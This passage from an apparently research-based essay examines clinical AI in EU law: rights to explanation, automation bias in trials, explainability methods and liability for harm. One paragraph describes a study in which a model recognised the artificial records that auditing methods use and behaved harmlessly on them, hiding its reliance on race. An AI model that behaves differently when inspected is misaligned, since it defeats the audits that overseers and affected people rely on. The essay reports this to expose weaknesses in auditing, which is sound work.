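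The hospital would not have to write this letter after an ordinary alert, because a doctor decides on the treatment. The letter would still be a sensible answer to a patient who asked, and preparing a template would be most of the work.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Legal scholars had argued about the right to an explanation since before the GDPR applied. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR requires an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of why it reached a particular decision.

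Their main argument was that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, which is not binding. Article 22 lists human intervention and the right to contest a decision, but not an explanation, although the legislators had considered adding one. Articles 13 and 14 could not require reasons for a particular decision either, because the controller gives the notices they require before it has made one. Since Article 15 uses almost the same words, they concluded that it must have the same limited meaning. They added that Article 22 covers few decisions, because it applies only to those that are solely automated.

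Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that one could separate the system from the decision so neatly, since someone who fully understands a system can often work out why it gave a certain result. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued that the GDPR, read as a whole, gives people a right to "legible" decisions, which they can understand without expert help. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected that even a good explanation would often be of little use to an individual, and thought that audits and impact assessments might protect people better.

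*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* largely decides the legal question in favour of Selbst, Powles, Malgieri and Comandé. The CJEU found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h), using recital 71 to interpret it, and extended that right to the result as well as the mechanism. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the scope is narrow, which matters a great deal in medicine because a doctor usually makes the final decision. The judges also suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. This resembles a method that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell soon after their paper with Floridi, which tells people what would have had to be different for a better outcome.

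Edwards and Veale's objection stands. An explanation may help a patient notice a wrong pulse reading, but she cannot tell from it whether the model works less well for women or for patients over 80.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap that Article 22 leaves, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone affected by a decision can ask for an explanation if the deployer based it on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

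The right covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so it excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The sepsis model is one of these, so a patient cannot use Article 86 to ask about her alert. The same is true of most software that reads scans.

Annex III includes some uses in health care. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples such as software that distributes scarce hours of home care, checks who is eligible for a breast screening invitation or prioritises patients in an emergency department "without performing clinical assessment". Software that schedules appointments or estimates how long a patient will need a bed is outside the category. As a result, a patient may have a right to an explanation of a decision based on a tool that only sorts a queue, but not of one based on a tool that assesses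 how ill she is.

The right to an explanation is less clear when a triage tool is also a medical device. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), reads the Commission's draft as applying both classifications, which would preserve the right. However, a passage quoted in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026) mentions only the device classification. Osborne Clarke's reading fits the law better, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, contains a rule for systems with both classifications. The draft guidelines are not binding in any case.

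Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The research group AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR has priority, so a patient would use Article 86 mainly when a member of staff was involved in the decision.

Patients probably cannot use their right under Article 86 until 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that most of the AI Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from the later date. From then, deployers must also tell people when they use one of these systems to make or support decisions about them. A separate rule already requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

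| What the patient can obtain | Sepsis alarm that a doctor weighs | Emergency triage score that staff follow by routine | Normal scan with no human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general notice about the use of her data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of her score or report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation under the GDPR | No | Probably | Almost certainly |
| An explanation under the AI Act, from December 2027 | No | Probably, if the GDPR gives her none | No |

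### Italy's principles for AI in health care

Italy has gone further than EU law requires. In October 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, published ten points on the use of AI in national health services. They cover familiar duties such as the legal basis, the impact assessment and security, but also three principles that the authority took from Italian administrative case law:

- **Knowability.** Patients have a right to know that a decision involves automated processing and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
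- **Non-exclusivity.** A person must be able to check the software's decision and to confirm or reject it.
- **Non-discrimination.** Controllers should use reliable systems, check them regularly and correct the causes of errors, because errors can lead to discrimination.

The Garante's document is guidance, but Article 7 of Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence has since made similar ideas binding. It gives patients a right to know that AI is in use and leaves decisions on prevention, diagnosis and treatment to medical professionals. An Italian hospital would therefore find it very hard to justify using software that reports scans without a human reader, even with the patient's consent. The law does not specify how detailed the information about AI must be, so a general notice may be enough.

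### Does consent to treatment require disclosure?

Doctors must also obtain informed consent before they treat a patient. This duty comes from medical law and ethics, and it differs between countries. It may require a doctor to mention AI even when the GDPR does not.

In a chapter of Akin, Klimbacher and Ziccardi's *Smart Cities, Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Law* (2024), Malwina Wójcik-Suffia discusses whether doctors must tell patients that they used AI, drawing on a 2019 article by the American law professor Glenn Cohen. The argument against a general duty is that doctors do not list everything that shaped their advice. A surgeon, for example, does not tell patients which textbooks she has read. On this view, a doctor who consults software as one source among several need not mention it unless the patient asks, and the argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more common.

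Wójcik-Suffia describes three situations in which a doctor may have to tell a patient that software was used. The first is when the software plays a substantial part in the decision. Some countries base the duty to disclose on what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others on what a reasonable doctor would disclose. A duty is more likely under the patient-centred test. She cites research in which people tended to find automated diagnosis "dehumanising", which suggests that many would want to know if it was used.

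A doctor should also mention the software if its accuracy for this patient is uncertain, because its use then resembles an experimental treatment. For example, developers may have tested a cancer detector mostly on people from other ethnic groups. Doctors can warn patients about this limit only if they know about it, so disclosure depends on what the company tells the hospital.

The remaining situation concerns software designed to serve a goal other than the patient's health. If a program recommends the cheaper of two treatments because its designers built it to save money, a patient who does not know this cannot properly choose between them.

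These exceptions are more useful than a rule to disclose every use of AI. If hospitals added a sentence about AI to every consent form, patients would probably stop reading it, and the sentence would not tell them when the software mattered. A ward that uses the sepsis model could mention it in the admission leaflet, because a nurse and a doctor follow up each alert. A hospital that wants software to report scans on its own should ask patients beforehand and offer them a human reader.

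Some patients would rather not know everything software can reveal about them. Wójcik-Suffia points out that autonomy includes a right not to know, which people often invoke about incurable hereditary diseases. A patient who has an X-ray of a broken rib has not asked for an estimate of her risk of dementia. If a hospital's software can produce such predictions, the hospital should ask her what she wants to learn before running them, because once a risk score is in her record, she may come across it when she asks for a copy of the record.

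## Do human review and explanations catch the machine's errors?

The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR both rely on a person who can overrule the software. This protects patients only if that person notices when the software is wrong, and in experiments clinicians often didn't. Yet in two large breast screening studies, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it.

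### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions;
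- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For the sepsis model, the company could show nurses the readings behind each score, warn them when blood results are missing and let them dismiss an alert. The AI Act's requirements for medical devices, including those on human oversight, apply from August 2028.

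The article does not require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. A company could argue that a paragraph on automation bias in the instructions is enough to keep users aware of it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the focus on providers, because the system's design and the setting where people use it both contribute to the bias. A nurse with twelve patients has less time to question a score than a nurse with four, and the company has no control over staffing.

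### The experiments of 2023

Two experiments from 2023 made automation bias a central concern in medical AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

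| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The other experiment tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, gave clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part, and about half of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions. The explanations were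 heat maps highlighting the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model.

The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used a normal model with heat maps. Without heat maps, a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 and over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps, which should have helped them see that the model was using the wrong evidence, reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, and that improvement could be due to chance.

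### Newer trials, with errors in both directions

In a British pilot study from July 2026, readers using AI detected fewer of the cancers that the software had missed, but its false marks did not make them less accurate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. The product failed to mark 14 of the cancers. Readers detected 71% of these on their own but only 39% with the AI, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely when using it. Of the healthy cases with false marks, they correctly dismissed 39% with the AI and 21% without it.

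The study was small, and two thirds of the cases had cancer, compared with well under 1% in real screening. But the pattern makes sense, because a reader can inspect a false mark and reject it, but has nothing to inspect when the machine leaves a cancer unmarked.

Training clinicians in the limits of AI does not seem to protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given chatbot answers with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct answers. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot, found that participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in wrong advice but still accepted half of it.

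In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, about half with an AI assistant. The doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses agreed with it, compared with 38.8% when they could not see it. This second difference was not statistically significant, and the assistant's manufacturer employed part of the research team.

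Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them, yet on average they did no better with its help, because they gave its predictions too little weight.

### Do doctors lose skill?

A doctor who loses the ability to work without AI is also less able to notice its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported the first sign of such a loss. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share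 in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences may explain it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking for polyps. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, counting those with AI) than in the first (795), so the doctors may have been more hurried.

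Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly different from the start. For experienced doctors, the share stayed between 27% and 28%. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study at a single centre, by a team that included the software's developers. That study also found no decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved.

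The Norwegian study is better evidence than the Polish one because it followed each doctor through all three phases. It is still too small to rule out a moderate loss, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

### How heat maps and feature attributions work

Explanation methods are meant to show which parts of the input led to a model's answer. They could help provide the explanations that patients can sometimes claim under the GDPR, but their main expected benefit is that a doctor who sees a bad reason for an answer will reject it.

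To make the simplest heat map, software calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel on its own would change the model's score for a disease, then colours the most influential pixels. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, uses a late stage of the network, where the network has condensed the image into a coarse grid of detected patterns. It weights each pattern by its influence on the score, adds the patterns up and stretches the grid over the image. Because the grid is coarse, many medical heat maps look blurry.

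Feature attribution does something similar for numbers such as pulse and temperature. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose the sepsis model gives an average patient a risk of 5%. One patient's fast pulse alone would raise it to 9%, her fever alone to 8%, and both together to 18%. The pulse contributes 4 points if SHAP adds it first and 10 if SHAP adds it after the fever, so SHAP assigns it the average, 7 points. The same calculation gives 6 points for the fever, which accounts for the rest of the 13-point increase.

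### Tests that exposed their weaknesses

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test for heat maps. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. They mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. Grad-CAM passed the test.

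Arun and colleagues (2021) applied this test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They also checked whether the maps covered the actual abnormality and whether two networks trained in the same way produced similar maps. Each of the eight methods failed at least one test. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that all seven methods they tested located diseases less accurately than radiologists who outlined them by hand.

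Feature attributions can also hide what a model does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that classified offenders by race alone. Attribution methods test a model on artificial records with altered values. This model recognised those records and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations often named an irrelevant feature instead of race. A dishonest company could use the same trick, so an auditor should not rely on attributions alone.

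A technically correct explanation can still mislead. A heat map over the lower left lung shows that this area influenced the network's output, but not whether the network detected pneumonia, a rib or a fault in the image. A doctor who expects pneumonia there may take the map as confirmation.

In some studies, explanations barely improved clinicians' accuracy even when the AI was mostly right. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. Explanations did improve accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but all the advice in that study was correct, so anything that made people trust it more would have looked helpful.

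Heat maps are more useful to developers than to doctors, because developers can examine many of them together. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used heat maps to discover that networks relied partly on text markers at the edges of X-rays. They then confirmed the problem with other tests, which a doctor with one patient and one heat map cannot do.

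### Validation, explanation or simpler models

The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not demand explanations at the expense of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium works. Evidence that a treatment works justifies its use, and plausible theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. For example, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, confident that this would save lives, until a trial showed that some of these drugs increased deaths.

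Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that today's explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. They said regulators should instead require thorough testing on patients from several places, but that explanations could still help find faults in a model.

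In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She recommended models that people can read directly, such as a short points score, and disputed the common belief that these are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, many different models often perform about equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple.

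The best example in her favour is a model that Caruana and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. Because the model was readable, doctors could see the rule and remove it. Validation on records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since the rule made the predictions more accurate.

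But readable models do not guarantee better supervision. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked laypeople to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large errors, perhaps because they had more information to take in.

London and Ghassemi's group are right about what should decide whether a model reaches patients, but their position depends on good validation, which many products lack. Their position also doesn't help a nurse recognise when the model is wrong about her patient. Rudin's advice suits the sepsis model, which uses pulse, temperature and blood results. The company should at least have to show that its neural network finds clearly more cases than a readable score. Rudin's case is weaker for scans, where single pixels mean nothing and neural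 networks have a much larger advantage.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of the second readings. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those of the women with the highest risk.

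In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-supported screening missed more cancers than double reading. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, and found 12% fewer in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of more than 18%, and the researchers had set the limit at 20%. AI-supported reading found 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with the same specificity.

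PRAIM, the German study, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use the AI. They used it more often for mammograms that looked normal, so the researchers had to correct for this. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

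| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women called back for more tests, with and without AI | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| Workload | 44% fewer readings | No comparison with the control group |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | No figures |

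The Swedish figures for detection, call-backs and workload come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), which notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis is a particular concern in PRAIM because more than half of the additional cancers there were early growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become dangerous.

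PRAIM also recorded how often people and software corrected each other. The AI tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI group.

Corrections in the other direction were much rarer. The AI tagged 154,891 mammograms in its group as normal. At least one radiologist disagreed in 8,032 of these cases and referred them for joint discussion, and 20 of the women had cancer. Human review therefore caught some of the machine's errors, about one cancer per 7,700 mammograms tagged as normal. Nobody knows yet how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed, because counting them requires figures on interval cancers.

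### Why the results differ

The experiments contained far more wrong advice than screening does. Suppose a very experienced radiologist would grade 75% of mammograms correctly without help, and otherwise behaves like the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. She would grade more accurately with the software as long as it was wrong in fewer than about one in five cases. She would grade less accurately at the 30% error rate set in the experiment. A radiologist with strong automation bias can therefore still do better with AI if the AI is wrong rarely enough.

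Results also depend on the task. Sánchez found that AI improved performance in narrow detection tasks, such as finding polyps, but the evidence for open-ended diagnosis was much weaker. A radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds, while a doctor may need further tests to check a suggested diagnosis. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone.

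*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that the most junior doctors improved most with AI in a Taiwanese study but were the most easily misled in the German experiment. A trial with specialists is therefore a poor guide to how trainees would perform with AI on a night shift.

The results also depend on what the AI is compared with. The Swedish trial compared it with two radiologists, a demanding standard, while the Spanish doctors in the control group could not look anything up. Screening programmes also keep safeguards that experiments lack, such as a joint discussion before calling a woman back.

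### Working arrangements with evidence behind them

In PRAIM, the safety-net alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a conclusion, so it could not influence the first look. The "normal" tags were visible from the start, and radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms with this tag and 67 seconds on the others. Normal images are easier to read, but the tag may also have encouraged radiologists to hurry.

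Trial evidence is mixed on whether doctors should see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised chatbot. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors with ordinary resources scored 75%. The two AI groups did not differ significantly overall, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first did better on final diagnoses and next steps.

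One reason may be that the doctors' answers also influenced the software's. When the software received a doctor's answers before giving its own, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. Because such a second opinion is not independent, a hospital that wants doctors to go first should keep their answers from the software until it has given its own.

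**Using AI as one of two readers** has the strongest support, because the Swedish trial was randomised and measured missed cancers. A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. When the researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed from the old ones.

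A hospital can record every case in which staff reject the software's advice and later check whether the staff were right. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. An audit should also include cases where staff agreed with the software, because automation bias leads staff to accept wrong advice. None of these studies tested whether audits reduce errors, so the case for audits rests on common sense.

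None of these arrangements fits the sepsis model well, because no nurse can assess every patient every hour. But on their regular rounds, nurses could record their own judgement before they see the score, as triage nurses can. The hospital could also review every sepsis case in which the score was low. To test its oversight, it could give nurses old cases with some deliberately wrong scores and count how many of the wrong scores they catch.

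## Who answers when clinical AI harms a patient?

Suppose the sepsis model estimates the risk for a woman on a surgical ward at 4% all night, well below the 10% at which it alerts a nurse. In the morning a nurse finds her feverish and confused, and two days later she dies of sepsis. Her blood results had never reached the software that night, and it had filled the gaps with typical values.

The patient's family can ask who deserves blame, which is a question of moral responsibility. They can also ask whether the hospital handled her data properly. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the hospital must be able to prove that it did, mainly to the data protection authority, but this proof does not compensate the family. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and some forms of it apply even when no one is to blame.

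### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer has this control. A learning machine develops its own rules from experience, so neither can fully predict its behaviour, and blaming either would be unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility do not work for them.

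Matthias's argument only partly fits clinical AI, because he was thinking of machines that go on learning in use, while manufacturers usually freeze a clinical model before they sell it. The manufacturer still cannot foresee which cases the model will miss, but it can measure how many. If it sells a model that misses two in ten cases, it is responsible for judging that rate acceptable, much as a drug company is responsible for a known side effect. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a similar argument about military robots in 2016.

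Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, including a lack of anyone to blame and a lack of anyone who can explain what happened. Better documentation could make it possible to explain what happened but still leave no one to blame. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a gap, because people have several ways of holding each other responsible and can adapt them to new technology. John Danaher (2022) accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are welcome, because they can spare people the blame for tragic choices in which every option harms someone.

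The harder problem in the sepsis case is that many people each controlled a small part of what happened. An engineer decided how to fill in missing values, a manager bought the software, and someone else planned the night shift. In the literature on AI devices, Semedo and colleagues found a related concern that developers often answer for the algorithm but not for the clinical task it performs.

### Clinicians as a "moral crumple zone"

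When responsibility is spread this thinly, people may blame whoever was closest to the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's account a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot switched off and left the pilots to handle a situation they had rarely practised.

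A British case that did not involve AI shows how this can happen in a hospital. Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis in Leicester in 2011. A computer failure had delayed his blood results by several hours, and the ward was short of staff. A jury convicted his doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, of gross negligence manslaughter. She was struck off the medical register in 2018, but the Court of Appeal reinstated her that August. The jury found that she had made serious errors herself, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but no one was convicted over the computer system.

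AI may also make a doctor's mistake look worse. In a 2025 American experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 73% did when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient. The difference from the first group could be due to chance, so the AI's error did not clearly help the radiologist. In most European countries, judges decide such cases without a jury, and they may reason differently.

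Clinicians in the EU also carry most of the formal responsibility. UNRIC notes that they are accountable under the law and professional ethics for decisions they make with AI, even if they do not fully understand how it works. Training them to resist automation bias does not remove this burden, because they still do not control the software's design or the ward's staffing.

### Three routes to compensation

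| Route | Against whom | What the family must prove | Must someone be at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence under national law | The hospital or the doctor | Careless conduct that caused the death | Yes |
| Product liability | The company | A defect that caused the death | No |
| Article 82 GDPR | A controller or processor | A breach of the GDPR that caused damage | Yes, but the law presumes it |

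No European court appears to have published a judgment on compensation for a patient harmed by a machine-learning system's wrong prediction. The cases that reached courts or regulators, such as *Prismall* in England and the Friuli decisions in Italy, concerned the use of data. Any forecast of how courts will decide injury claims therefore rests on the legislation and on cases about other medical products.

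### Negligence of the hospital or doctor

The family would normally sue the hospital, which is legally responsible for its employees and carries insurance. The family has to show that the staff fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional and that the patient would otherwise have lived.

The claim is strongest if the mistake had little to do with the software. If the nurse recorded a pulse of 130 at midnight and did nothing, the hospital can hardly defend her by pointing to a score of 4%. The family could also argue that the hospital was badly organised, for example if it trusted the model enough to cut its night rounds, if it skipped a local test, or if it ignored the company's warning about missing blood results. From August 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to follow the instructions for such software and monitor it, and a breach of those duties will be useful evidence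 of carelessness.

If the patient showed no clear signs, the claim will probably fail on the standard of care. A doctor can usually rely on a certified device that she has no reason to doubt, and the profession has no settled standard for when to distrust a low score.

Causation is the other common obstacle, and countries treat it differently. Suppose prompt antibiotics would have given this patient a 45% chance of survival, and late treatment gave her 25%. An English court would probably dismiss the claim, because she would more likely than not have died even with prompt treatment. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a cancer patient whose chance of recovery had fallen from 42% to 25% after a negligent delay. French courts treat a lost chance as a loss in itself, so the family could receive part of the full compensation.

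In Germany, a claimant must convince the court, almost to the point of certainty, that the error caused the injury. But if the error was gross and of a kind that could cause the injury, the civil code presumes that it did, and the hospital must prove otherwise. German law also presumes an error when harm results from a risk that the hospital could fully control. Courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment, but it is unclear whether it covers a neural network that the hospital cannot inspect.

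French public hospitals can be liable for defective equipment even without fault. In *Dutrueux* (2011), where a faulty heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery, the CJEU held that EU product liability law allowed this. It reasoned that the directive then in force covered producers and suppliers, not hospitals that only used a product. The same reasoning probably applies under the new directive.

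### The maker's liability under the new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software sold on its own was a product. The new directive lists software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), recital 13 adds that developers of software, including AI systems, should be treated as manufacturers.

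The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and products launched earlier stay under the old rules. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither directive. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. The Directive has no express rule for a model first sold in 2025 and retrained in 2027, though a court might well treat a major retraining as a new product.

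The family can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. National law determines whether they also receive money for grief or for the patient's suffering. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can sue its importer or authorised representative instead. No contract can exclude this liability.

### When is a clinical model defective?

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Missing one case does not prove that a model is defective. If the company stated that the model finds 80% of sepsis cases, it will argue that the missed patient was among the other 20%.

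The family has a partial answer. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", a description that fits a sepsis alarm well. But this is only one of several factors, and a court is unlikely to expect an alarm to catch every case. The family's best argument is that the blood results were missing, and a hospital is entitled to expect software to report that it lacks essential data instead of displaying a reassuring 4%.

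They could also show that the model works much worse for a group the patient belonged to. *Boston Scientific* (2015), a CJEU case on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, may help. The judges ruled that if devices of the same model have an abnormal potential to fail, a court may treat each of them as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. They reasoned that patients who depend on such devices can expect a very high level of safety.

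The Directive accounts for software changing after sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning and judge its safety up to the moment it leaves the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control, so it is liable if an update makes the model worse or if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. If drift makes the model miss more cases each year and the manufacturer does nothing, it cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe when sold. A better later version does not by itself make the old one defective.

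A hospital may be liable as a manufacturer if it retrains a model on its own patients' data without the company's consent and changes it substantially. The same could apply to a hospital that builds a model for its own wards. In both cases, liability may depend on whether the hospital uses the software "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase that fits private clinics better than tax-funded hospitals.

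### Disclosure and presumptions

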